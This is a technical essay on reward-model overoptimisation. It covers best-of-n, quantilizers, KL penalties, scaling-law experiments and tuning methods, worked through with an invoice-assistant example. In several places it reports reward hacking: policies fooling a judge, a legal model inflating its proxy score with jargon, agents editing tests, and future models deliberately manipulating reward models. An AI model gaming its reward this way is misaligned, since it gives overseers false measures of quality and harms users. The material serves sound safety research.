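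Best-of-Poisson comes very close to the KL optimum with only one parameter. When Khalaf and colleagues matched the two on average percentile, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence was at most 0.007 nats higher. This makes it a low-compute substitute for KL-penalised training on percentile scores, but it does not correct a reward model that ranks the wrong replies first.

For high stakes, the more useful property may be that μ need not be a whole number. Ordinary best-of-n has no setting between one draft and two, so for invoices the limit on hidden cost jumps from 50 cents to €1. With μ = 0.3, the assistant sends its first draft 74% of the time and otherwise picks from two or more, which makes the limit 65 cents.

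### Marking down unfamiliar drafts

All of these variants restrain the choice without asking which scores are likely to be wrong. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that the method of Huang and colleagues treats all unusual replies alike, so that it also rejects some that are really better. They lower the score of each draft according to how unfamiliar it looks to the reward model:

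$$\text{cautious score} = \text{proxy score} - \lambda \cdot \text{unfamiliarity}$$

To measure unfamiliarity, Yu and colleagues train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal activations at one layer. They train it only on ordinary replies from the language model, with no labels for right and wrong. Its prediction error is small on similar replies and large on strange ones. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long used such errors to reward an agent for exploring, which is why Yu and colleagues describe their penalty as curiosity in reverse. Calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as running the reward model.

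They generated answers with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored them with OASST, and trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems, so the other two tests contain problems unlike those it had seen. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any n up to 512, then the accuracy at n = 512, both in per cent.

| Test | Proxy score alone | Proxy score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
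| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty clearly helps. On GSM8K it removes most of the decline at large n and also raises the peak, whereas InferenceTimePessimism seldom beat the peak of best-of-n with a well-tuned n. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy on GSM8K improves steadily with n, but their figures show it falling 1.5 points from its peak. In the two harder tests, the company's best policy would have been to ignore the reward model and send the most familiar-looking answer. On BigBench-Hard the reward model was so misleading that the answer it ranked best of 512 was correct less than 2% of the time.

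The penalty's weight matters, but it doesn't need precise tuning. With the two parts on a common scale, GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2, 80.2% with 0.6 and 81.0% with 0.8. The choice of prediction target matters more. When the second network learned to predict a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy at n = 512 was at most 74.9% at any weight. A more powerful predictor also did slightly worse than a simple one, because its predictions were accurate even on unfamiliar replies.

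The penalty detects formatting, among other things. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of a thousand. The answer ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another example, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th place to first.

An unchecked promise to pay an invoice would be harder to catch because it is ordinary business English in the usual format, and one in a thousand of the predictor's training replies would contain such a promise. The penalty might instead lower the score of the rare reply that asks a supplier to confirm its bank details. The method still chooses among n drafts from the reference distribution, so expected hidden cost can't exceed n times k. These experiments counted right answers, so they give no reason to assume a lower figure.

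## Measurements of where more optimisation lowers true quality

A designer who knows the limits on hidden cost still doesn't know when a higher proxy score stops bringing better replies. Finding this out requires comparing the proxy score with a more trustworthy one as optimisation gets stronger. Researchers have done this many times since 2022. They often find that the more trustworthy score peaks, but where it peaks depends on the reward model, the data and the prompts.

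### The founding experiments

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion. A language model wrote pairs of replies to ordinary instructions, and the researchers labelled the reply with the higher gold score as the better one. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing. They then optimised against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

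The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas describe the average gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

R is the gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. A larger α makes the gain rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it peak sooner. The researchers fitted both numbers separately for each method. This β is not the KL coefficient, which was zero in most of their runs.

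"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. The formula then held in tests up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, so it is probably more than a convenient fit. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy. The paper kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

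### Where the fitted curves peak

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd. Setting this to zero gives the position and height of the peak:

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R = \beta d$$

In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, true quality under best-of-n peaks at d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 drafts.

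| n | KL in nats | Average gain in true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 2.26 | 0.94 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 0.94 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The peak is very flat. A company that used either 25 or 1,400 drafts would lose only 6% of the possible gain, and a small test might not detect that loss. But the limit on hidden harm is proportional to the number of drafts, so it is 56 times higher with 1,400 than with 25. Going all the way to the peak therefore adds very little average quality and a lot of exposure to rare harms.

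Small errors in the fit also move the peak a long way. If β were 0.2 instead of 0.25, the best n would be about 1,400. Reinforcement learning is just as sensitive. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats.

### What moves the peak

With larger proxy reward models, more optimisation was possible before true quality fell. For best-of-n, the fitted coefficients α and β both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every proxy, while β fell as the proxies grew, so true quality peaked at a higher level and after more optimisation.

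More comparisons helped too, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did barely better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

True quality peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the proxy overstated their gains by almost the same amount. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with. The researchers tried only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence that policy size hardly matters in general.

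The KL at which true quality peaks under one method cannot be used to predict where it peaks under another. For best-of-n, KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the last one, and without a penalty KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that increase may do nothing for quality. For example, an assistant that switched from British to American spelling would increase its KL without writing better or worse replies. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores instead, the gold scores looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak.

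In reinforcement learning, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the KL penalty coefficient. A stronger penalty acted like early stopping because it made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL without raising the gold score, which widened the gap between the two.

People often cite this result against KL penalties, but the researchers had seen some evidence that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default ones. Their training algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version, which restrains training even without an explicit penalty.

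Developers can also postpone the decline by collecting new human ratings during training and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same in each. Every round gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and adding up the k rounds gives

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further round adds less. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern from later experiments on repeated retraining.

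### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) treats β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) as the score of a reply, where β is again the KL coefficient. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on pairs of replies, adjusting it until this implied score is higher for the reply that people preferred. Overoptimisation can still occur without a separate reward model.

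In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of the KL coefficient. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. When the KL constraint was loose, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

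The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. This is consistent with the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters, because in these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so a small policy means a small reward model. IPO's loss function is the likely reason it led to so little decline. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected reply widens, so training always pushes the gap wider. IPO's loss sets a fixed target for the gap and penalises overshooting it.

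The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these data don't show which of those two curves is right.

The peak also could not be detected from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between a model's win rate and its accuracy at telling preferred replies from rejected ones. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models were better at both. A falling training loss did not indicate a higher win rate either.

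"Thinking" reward models, which reason before they give a score, beat simpler ones in validation tests, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy optimises against them. This is a reason for designers to be cautious about relying on the weak evidence Gao and colleagues found earlier that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well.

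### Measurements on newer models

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias published the most direct successor to the 2022 experiments, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 drafts on 128 new prompts.

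They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their theory treats the true values of replies as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Somebody who could see the true values of N such replies and pick the best would gain at most about σ√(2 ln N). A set of m comparisons involves at most 2m replies, and only some fraction p of them will be relevant to a given prompt. If the policy also has a KL budget K, then

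$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pm)\}}$$

Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pm), a bigger budget can't raise this limit, because the data contain no further information about which replies are good. More data raises the limit only slowly, from 3.6σ with 30,000 comparisons to 4.2σ with 300,000 when p = 0.01.

In the experiments, the height of the peak closely followed the square root of the logarithm of m. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for the plain logarithm and 57% for a straight line in m. The square root fit clearly better than the plain logarithm only for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with an approximation of the best policy under a KL penalty.

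Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the data. For best-of-n, their upper and lower bounds imply that ten times as many comparisons would justify between three and ten times as many drafts. Their experiments tested how high true quality peaks, so the advice about where to stop relies more on theory. Generating that many more drafts would also raise the upper bound on hidden harm three- to tenfold, and more comparisons of ordinary replies might not lower the rate of rare harms.

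KL figures also vary widely between set-ups. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model got 42 of 84 test examples right early in training, at a logged KL of 0.0009 nats. That fell to 37 at 0.002 nats and 28 at 0.007 nats, all within the first tenth of the run, while the proxy reward rose. By the end, on a larger test of 320 examples, the model got 141 wrong that it used to get right, and gained four. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

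A KL of 0.002 nats looks like almost no change compared with the several nats at which earlier experiments peaked. Part of the difference may come from how the KL was recorded. If the log records an average per token, as is common in this kind of training, the last figure would come to about 2 nats for a 300-token answer. A designer has to check exactly what the researchers measured before borrowing a KL threshold from their paper.

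Optimising against a judge can lower true accuracy even when the judge can see the right answers. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model on primary-school maths, with a larger one as the judge. The judge had the correct answer to every problem, but the policy learned to fool it and true accuracy collapsed. Meanwhile, the gradient (the direction and size of the next training step) grew sharply. The researchers think such exploits often sit on narrow spikes in the reward, where a small change to something like formatting changes the score a lot. Penalising large gradients prevented the collapse and worked better than a KL penalty across their tests.

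If this holds up, a sudden rise in gradient size could alert developers to an exploit without any true scores. It would not catch every exploit, because the theory doesn't rule out a broad region where the judge is consistently wrong.

Sometimes no harmful effect appears. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a selector model chose the best of several candidate actions at every turn of an agent's work, and the higher pass rates came from legitimate solutions. A judge checked all 2,300 passing attempts for reward hacking, such as editing the tests. It flagged 17, with at most three in any setting and no significant increase over agents without the selector.

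### Why some problems get worse and others don't

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) offer an explanation for these mixed results. For problems with right and wrong answers, best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. With few drafts, the winner depends mostly on which group scores higher on average. With many drafts, it depends on which group has the more extreme scores.

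Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w for correct and wrong answers and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). If correct answers score better on average but wrong answers are more spread out, the best wrong answer catches up at about

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

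The number of drafts at which wrong answers catch up depends heavily on how spread out their scores are. When correct answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1, wrong answers catch up at about 7 drafts if their standard deviation is 1.5, about 260 if it is 1.3, and about 270,000 if it is 1.2. If the wrong answers' scores are no more spread out than the correct ones', accuracy keeps improving with more drafts.

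Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores in every setting, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so overoptimisation is a risk even with good recent reward models.

Their remedy needs no answer key. After at least 32 drafts, the system fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, treats the higher-scoring one as the correct answers, and stops drawing once it passes the estimated n\*. For one reward model especially prone to this failure, the method beat ordinary best-of-n with fewer drafts on the problems where accuracy would otherwise have fallen. It would probably miss the unchecked promises, which score higher than every good reply and are too rare to show up as a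 separate group.

### One turning point or several

Khalaf and colleagues tried to prove that the rise and fall is a general law. According to their theorem, average true value either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once as the setting gets stronger. The theorem applies to best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, and is meant to cover any true value that stays within fixed limits. Average true value can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, the last of which they call *reward grokking*.

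This would make tuning easy, because a designer who saw true value start to fall could be sure that the best setting was behind them. But the theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose a reply is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 36.8th and 90.5th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and is worth nothing otherwise. Best-of-n returns a reply from below rank u with probability uⁿ, so the average true value is

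$$f(n) = 0.905^n - 0.368^n + 0.999^n - 0.99^n$$

The value is 0.55 for one draft, 0.72 for 3, 0.28 for 30, 0.69 for 300 and 0.05 for 3,000, so the curve has two peaks. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

A narrower version does hold for best-of-n. Let r(u) be the true value of a reply at proxy rank u, and suppose that it changes smoothly. Integrating by parts gives

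$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du = r(1) - \int_0^1 r'(u)\,u^n\,du$$

and differentiating with respect to n gives

$$f'(n) = \int_0^1 r'(u)\,(-\ln u)\,u^n\,du$$

Since −ln u is positive, the function in front of uⁿ has the same sign as r′(u), and it doesn't depend on n. The mathematical result that Khalaf and colleagues relied on now applies properly, so f′ changes sign no more often than r′ does. This means the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than true value has as the proxy score rises. If replies get better up to some score and worse above it, the best-of-n curve has at most one peak. That pattern seems a reasonable assumption for many reward models, but the designer should check it by plotting true value against proxy rank.

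### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the best setting, called HedgeTune. For best-of-n it works as follows.

1. Collect a sample of replies from the reference distribution, each with a proxy score and a true score.
2. Convert the proxy scores to percentile ranks between 0 and 1.
3. Find the n at which the derivative of average true value is zero:

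$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

4. Round n to a whole number.

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative for ranks below e^(−1/n) and positive above it. For n = 10, the boundary is at the 90.5th percentile. Adding an eleventh draft moves probability from replies below roughly that rank to replies above it. Where true quality peaks, the true value lost equals the true value gained.

One of their examples can be solved exactly. A reply's true value is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is its score percentile as a fraction, so true value peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. The average true value of the reply chosen by best-of-n is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which is largest at n = √(12 × 13), or about 12.5. If the best possible reply is worth 1, a single draft is worth 0.19 on average, the highest-scoring of 12 or 13 drafts is worth 0.68,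 and the highest-scoring of 100 is worth 0.27.

Their first experiment used the same 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post as their test of soft best-of-n. They reversed the proxy for the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% and chose from up to 1,000 summaries at a time. A choice counted as a success if it was at least 10% better than a random summary. As the number of summaries grew, the success rate rose and then fell, and HedgeTune located the peak.

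The second experiment was more realistic. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters had written 12,600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and an established reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true scores. The researchers trained small proxies, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons. Half the proxies were trained on clean labels and half on labels with 25% random errors. Each combination of dataset size and label quality had four random seeds, making 32 proxies. The researchers tested them on 800 prompts.

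Many of the curves of true value against n rose and then fell, especially with noisy labels and little data. In those cases HedgeTune found the best n, and soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature reached the same peak and then stayed almost level as n grew. With some proxies, true value fell from the first extra draft, so the best n was 1. With others, it stayed flat or fell for a while and then rose at large n. All these proxies had the same architecture, so an n that works well for one reward model can work badly even for a similar one.

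The main obstacle to using HedgeTune is that it needs a sample of true scores. Khalaf and colleagues argue that a designer needs this sample only once, and that it could come from a language-model judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune then finds the best n according to that model's scores. If the model makes the same errors as the proxy, HedgeTune will recommend too many drafts.

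### What an average curve leaves out

If the company tuned its invoice assistant on 1,000 audited drafts, there would be a 37% chance that none of them contained an unchecked promise. In that case, HedgeTune would recommend generating as many drafts as the company's budget allowed. Ruling out a harm rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence takes a sample of about 3,000 drafts with no harmful replies, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million.

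Even a harm that appears in the samples may barely change the curve, because most of these studies measure true value with reward-model scores or win rates. If the gold model scores disastrous replies three standard deviations below average, and optimisation raises their share from 0.1% to 1%, the average falls by less than 0.03 standard deviations, while the overall gain might be one standard deviation. If such harm grows with n, the best n is below the measured peak.

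The same applies to the reassuring result for agents. The judge in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* looked for cheating in attempts that passed, since failed attempts earn no reward. But an agent can also do harm in a failed attempt, for example by deleting someone's files.

An average also hides differences between prompts. If more drafts raise accuracy from 50% to 95% on half the questions and lower it from 50% to 20% on the other half, the average still rises by 7.5 points. Gao and colleagues print what best-of-n chose for a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as n increased. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an explanation of potholes, which scored 0.55. The gold score went down and up again while the proxy score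 only rose. (The gold model also preferred the pothole to the sponge, so it isn't a perfect judge either.)

The proxy's reliability varies even between replies to the same prompt. Ono and colleagues show one group of replies in which the proxy puts just two on the wrong side of the average. One value of n for all prompts will therefore be too low for some and too high for others.

A peak measured on one set of prompts may occur at a different level of optimisation on another. Aouad and colleagues scored more than a million test replies, but to only 128 prompts. If one message in a thousand is of some dangerous kind, there is an 88% chance that a random sample of 128 contains none. The gold models may also be too similar to the proxies. In the 2022 experiments both had the same architecture, and the researchers warn that real human judgement might differ from a proxy in ways that another reward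 model does not.

They also expected their formulas to break down once models became capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which the models of 2022 could not do. Fraudsters who adapt to the assistant could cause a similar breakdown, and the best n for last year's invoices would then be a poor guide to the best n for this year's.

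## How the best setting changes with the stakes

A measured curve shows where extra optimisation stops improving the average reply, but it shows little about rare harms. A designer can account for these using the base cost k and the maximum probability ratio M, because expected hidden cost is at most M times k. M is at most 1/q for a quantilizer, n for best-of-n, and e^(R/β) for a KL penalty, where R is the range of the scores. The rules for how far each setting should move as the stakes rise are derived from these bounds under simple assumptions and are not published findings.

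### Staying under a fixed limit

Suppose a regulator caps expected hidden cost at C per decision. The system meets the cap if M is at most C/k, which gives

$$q \ge \frac{k}{C}, \qquad n \le \frac{C}{k}, \qquad \beta \ge \frac{R}{\ln(C/k)}$$

With k = 0.001 and C = 0.05, M can be as high as 50. The company could use a quantile fraction of 0.02 or more, up to 50 drafts, or a KL coefficient of at least 0.26 times the range of the scores.

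The condition on β is often much stricter than necessary, because the cap e^(R/β) also covers reference distributions in which nearly every reply has the lowest score. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest ratio is only about 1/β, so β = 0.02 would be enough instead of 0.26. Replacing each score with its percentile rank produces this even spread.

If the auditor limits hidden cost to €1 per invoice reply and k is 50 cents, M can be at most 2. The assistant could then use q = 0.5 (average score €1.20), two drafts (€1.19) or β = €2.89 (€1.14). If the auditor lowered the limit to 40 cents, no setting would meet it, because even exact imitation of the clerks has a hidden cost of 50 cents per reply and the bound is never lower than that. The company would have to make the reference behaviour safer, cap the payments, or have a person approve them.

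C and k do not translate into a KL budget in the same way, because a KL budget does not cap the probability ratio, as the one-in-a-million example showed. A budget for χ², the divergence that averages squared probability ratios, does not cap it either. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that under a fixed χ² budget, an action with base probability δ can rise to a probability of order √δ, which is far larger than δ when δ is small.

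A χ² budget does give a limit if the designer also knows the largest possible loss, L. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, expected hidden cost is then at most

$$k + \sqrt{\chi^2\, k\, L}$$

For invoices, where L is €500, keeping this below €5 requires a χ² of at most 0.081. A quantilizer has a χ² of at most 1/q − 1, so the χ² bound would allow only q = 0.93 or more. The simpler bound k/q allows q = 0.1 under the same €5 limit.

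### The three methods at equal risk

We can compare the methods fairly by giving each the same cap on M and seeing which gets the highest average score. The table shows this comparison for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last two rows show best-of-n and the KL penalty strengthened until their KL divergence matches the quantilizer's.

| Method | Maximum ratio | Average score | KL in nats |
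|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 0.950 | 2.30 |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 0.909 | 1.40 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 10 | 0.900 | 1.30 |
| Best of 26 | 26 | 0.963 | 2.30 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.037 | 27 | 0.963 | 2.30 |

At a cap of 10, the quantilizer performs best, followed by best-of-n and then the KL penalty. At 2.30 nats the order reverses, though the KL penalty beats best-of-n only in the fourth decimal place.

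The order reverses because the two limits restrict different things. A cap of 10 on M allows a reply to become up to ten times as likely, but no more. The best approach under this cap is to boost every good reply by the full factor of ten, as the quantilizer does. Best-of-n and the KL penalty reach that factor only at the very top of the ranking, so they leave most of the allowance unused. KL divergence has no such threshold, but each further increase in a reply's ratio adds more to the divergence than the last. The quantilizer boosts replies at the 91st and 99th percentiles equally, although those at the 99th score higher. Shifting some of the boost upwards would raise the average score at the same KL, but it would push the top replies past a ratio of 10.

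The best method depends on what is held fixed. A commenter on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* points out that quantilizing is optimal under a limit on worst-case cost, while best-of-n and reinforcement learning with a KL constraint are optimal by other criteria. The commenter adds that PPO seems to have trouble reaching the best trade-off between reward and KL, so a trained policy would probably do worse than the table shows.

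The quantilizer needs more drafts, however. With a batch of N drafts, the system can pick one of the top N/10 at random, and M stays at 10 whatever N is. Picking from the top two of 20 gives an average score of 0.929, and picking from the top ten of 100 gives 0.946. Sriraman and Block prove that this procedure falls short of the exact quantilizer by at most 1/N in win rate, which is the same as the average score here. They started instead from a penalty on large ratios and showed that the best policy under it is a uniform draw from the top 1/M of replies. A company that goes from ten drafts to a hundred can therefore improve its replies without raising its limit on hidden cost, if it picks at random from the top ten instead of always sending the highest-scoring draft.

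Methods with the same cap can cause different amounts of harm. If all the hidden harm is at the very top of the ranking, each of the three methods with a cap of 10 causes about ten times k. If the harm is spread evenly over the top tenth, the quantilizer still causes ten times k, but best-of-ten causes 6.5 times k and the KL penalty 6.3 times k. The quantilizer's advantage is its guarantee, so a designer who knows the harm is spread out this way might reasonably prefer best-of-ten.

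### Weighing the benefit against the worst case

A fixed limit ignores how much a better reply is worth. To include that, we can start from the objective that Carey uses, which looks for the strategy S with the best guaranteed performance:

$$\max_S \; \min_{I} \; E_{S}\left[U(a) + I(a)\right] \quad \text{where} \quad E_{ref}\left[I(a)\right] \ge -k$$

U is the proxy score, and I is the part of performance that the score leaves out. If this omitted part can only lower performance, the worst case is the average score minus M times k.

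Now suppose that a reply's benefit is B times its rank, so it rises evenly from nothing for the worst-ranked reply to B for the best. The average rank is 1 − q/2 for a quantilizer, n/(n+1) for best-of-n, and about 1 − β for a KL penalty applied to ranks, if β is small. The guarantees are

$$B\left(1 - \frac{q}{2}\right) - \frac{k}{q}, \qquad B\,\frac{n}{n+1} - nk, \qquad B(1-\beta) - \frac{k}{\beta}$$

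Setting each derivative to zero gives three square-root rules:

$$q = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{B}}, \qquad n = \sqrt{\frac{B}{k}} - 1, \qquad \beta \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{B}}$$

The table applies them with B = €1. The first row uses the base cost of routine messages, half a cent. The second uses four times that cost, and the third uses a hundred times the base cost, which is the 50 cents of invoices. Each guarantee is the average benefit minus the worst-case hidden cost.

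| Base cost k | Best q | Guarantee | Best n | Guarantee | Best β | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.005 | 0.1 | €0.90 | 13 | €0.86 | 0.07 | €0.86 |
| €0.02 | 0.2 | €0.80 | 6 | €0.74 | 0.14 | €0.72 |
| €0.50 | 1 | €0 | 1 | €0 | No limit | €0 |

Quadrupling the harm doubles q and β and roughly halves n. At a hundred times the harm, all three methods reduce to imitation, and imitation itself only breaks even. (The approximate rule for β would give 0.71 in the last row, where it no longer holds. A KL penalty should switch to imitation once k exceeds a sixth of B, and so should best-of-n. A quantilizer can still usefully depart from the reference until k reaches half of B.)

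#### A rule for any distribution of scores

Benefits rarely rise evenly with rank, but the quantilizer's rule has a general form. Lowering the cut-off lets in more replies. This improves the guarantee as long as the replies at the cut-off score higher than the current guarantee, just as a new pupil raises a class's average mark by scoring above it. The best cut-off t is therefore equal to the guarantee, which means that

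$$E_{ref}\left[\max(U(a) - t,\, 0)\right] = k$$

The designer lowers the cut-off until the average amount by which replies exceed it, counting replies below it as zero, equals the base cost. To estimate this cut-off, the designer needs only a sample of scored drafts and a value for k.

For routine messages, the solution is t = €1.96, which falls between the scores of brief and thorough drafts. The assistant should sample from all drafts that score above t, which means setting q = 0.1. Best-of-n could guarantee at most €1.84, using about 31 drafts, and a KL penalty at most €1.35, using a β of about 45 cents. For invoices, the solution is t = 60 cents, which is below even the lowest score, so the company should imitate its clerks. The auditor's €1 limit allowed q = 0.5 on invoices, but that setting would lower the company's guarantee from 60 cents to 20 cents.

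Under the general rule, the best q grows with the square root of the harm only for some distributions of benefits. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of €1, the best q is 0.014 at a base cost of half a cent, 0.048 at 2 cents and 0.57 at 50 cents. Quadrupling the harm from half a cent to 2 cents therefore multiplies q by 3.4 instead of 2. Normal scores have no upper limit, so selecting from a smaller top fraction keeps yielding better options. This makes a small q more attractive when the harm is small, and the designer has to raise q faster as the harm grows.

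#### Published relatives of the square root

A theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* has the same structure. An agent picks at random among states whose observed reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 1 − s. It may lose up to s by choosing a state worse than the best one. If a share c of all states is corrupt, the chance that it picks a corrupt one is at most c/s. The sum s + c/s is smallest at s = √c. With 0.1% of states corrupt, the agent should accept any observed reward above 0.968, and its regret is then at most about 0.06. The factor of 2 in the rule for q does not appear here because the loss is calculated from the lowest acceptable reward, not the average.

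Sriraman and Block derive another version for win rates. Their bound on the loss from best-of-n has one term proportional to n times the reward model's pairwise error rate, and another that shrinks roughly as χ²/n, where χ² measures how far the better policy lies from the reference. If we ignore constants and a logarithm, the best n is √(χ²/error rate), so it halves when the reward model makes four times as many errors.

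These theorems cover errors in the score but not harmful side effects, so they support the form of the rule more than its use for setting stakes. In both the theorems and the rule, risk grows in proportion to the strength of optimisation, while the shortfall in benefit shrinks in proportion.

### Which kinds of higher stakes call for caution

All three square-root rules depend only on the ratio k/B, so the best settings don't change when B and k grow in proportion, as they do when the contracts are ten times the size. This holds for β because it applies to ranks, not euros. This is a general property of decisions based on averages. According to *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023), the ranking of actions by expected utility stays the same under any cardinal transformation of the objective, such as a change from euros to cents.

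Higher stakes therefore justify optimising less only if the harm has grown faster than the benefit, the company is averse to large losses, or somebody has imposed a fixed limit. How much q should change depends on which of these applies.

| Change | q under a fixed limit C | q when weighing benefit against worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm four times as large | Four times as large | Twice as large |
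| Harm a hundred times as large | A hundred times as large | Ten times as large |
| Benefit four times as large | No change | Half as large |
| Benefit and harm ten times as large | Ten times as large | No change |

The second column gives the smallest q the limit allows, and q can never exceed 1. A fixed limit is much stricter than the other approach when harms grow. It also leaves out missed benefits, which matter if the better replies would themselves save lives or money.

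Risk aversion works by making large losses count for more than their size. Suppose the company treats a loss of L as if it were

$$T\left(e^{L/T} - 1\right)$$

with T, its tolerance for risk, at €2,000. A €500 loss then counts as €568, but a €5,000 loss counts as about €22,400. When the contracts grow tenfold, the benefit of a better reply also grows tenfold but the harm counts for 39 times as much. The ratio k/B rises by a factor of 3.9, and the best q roughly doubles. The same company would hardly need to adjust anything if its losses rose from €5 to €50.

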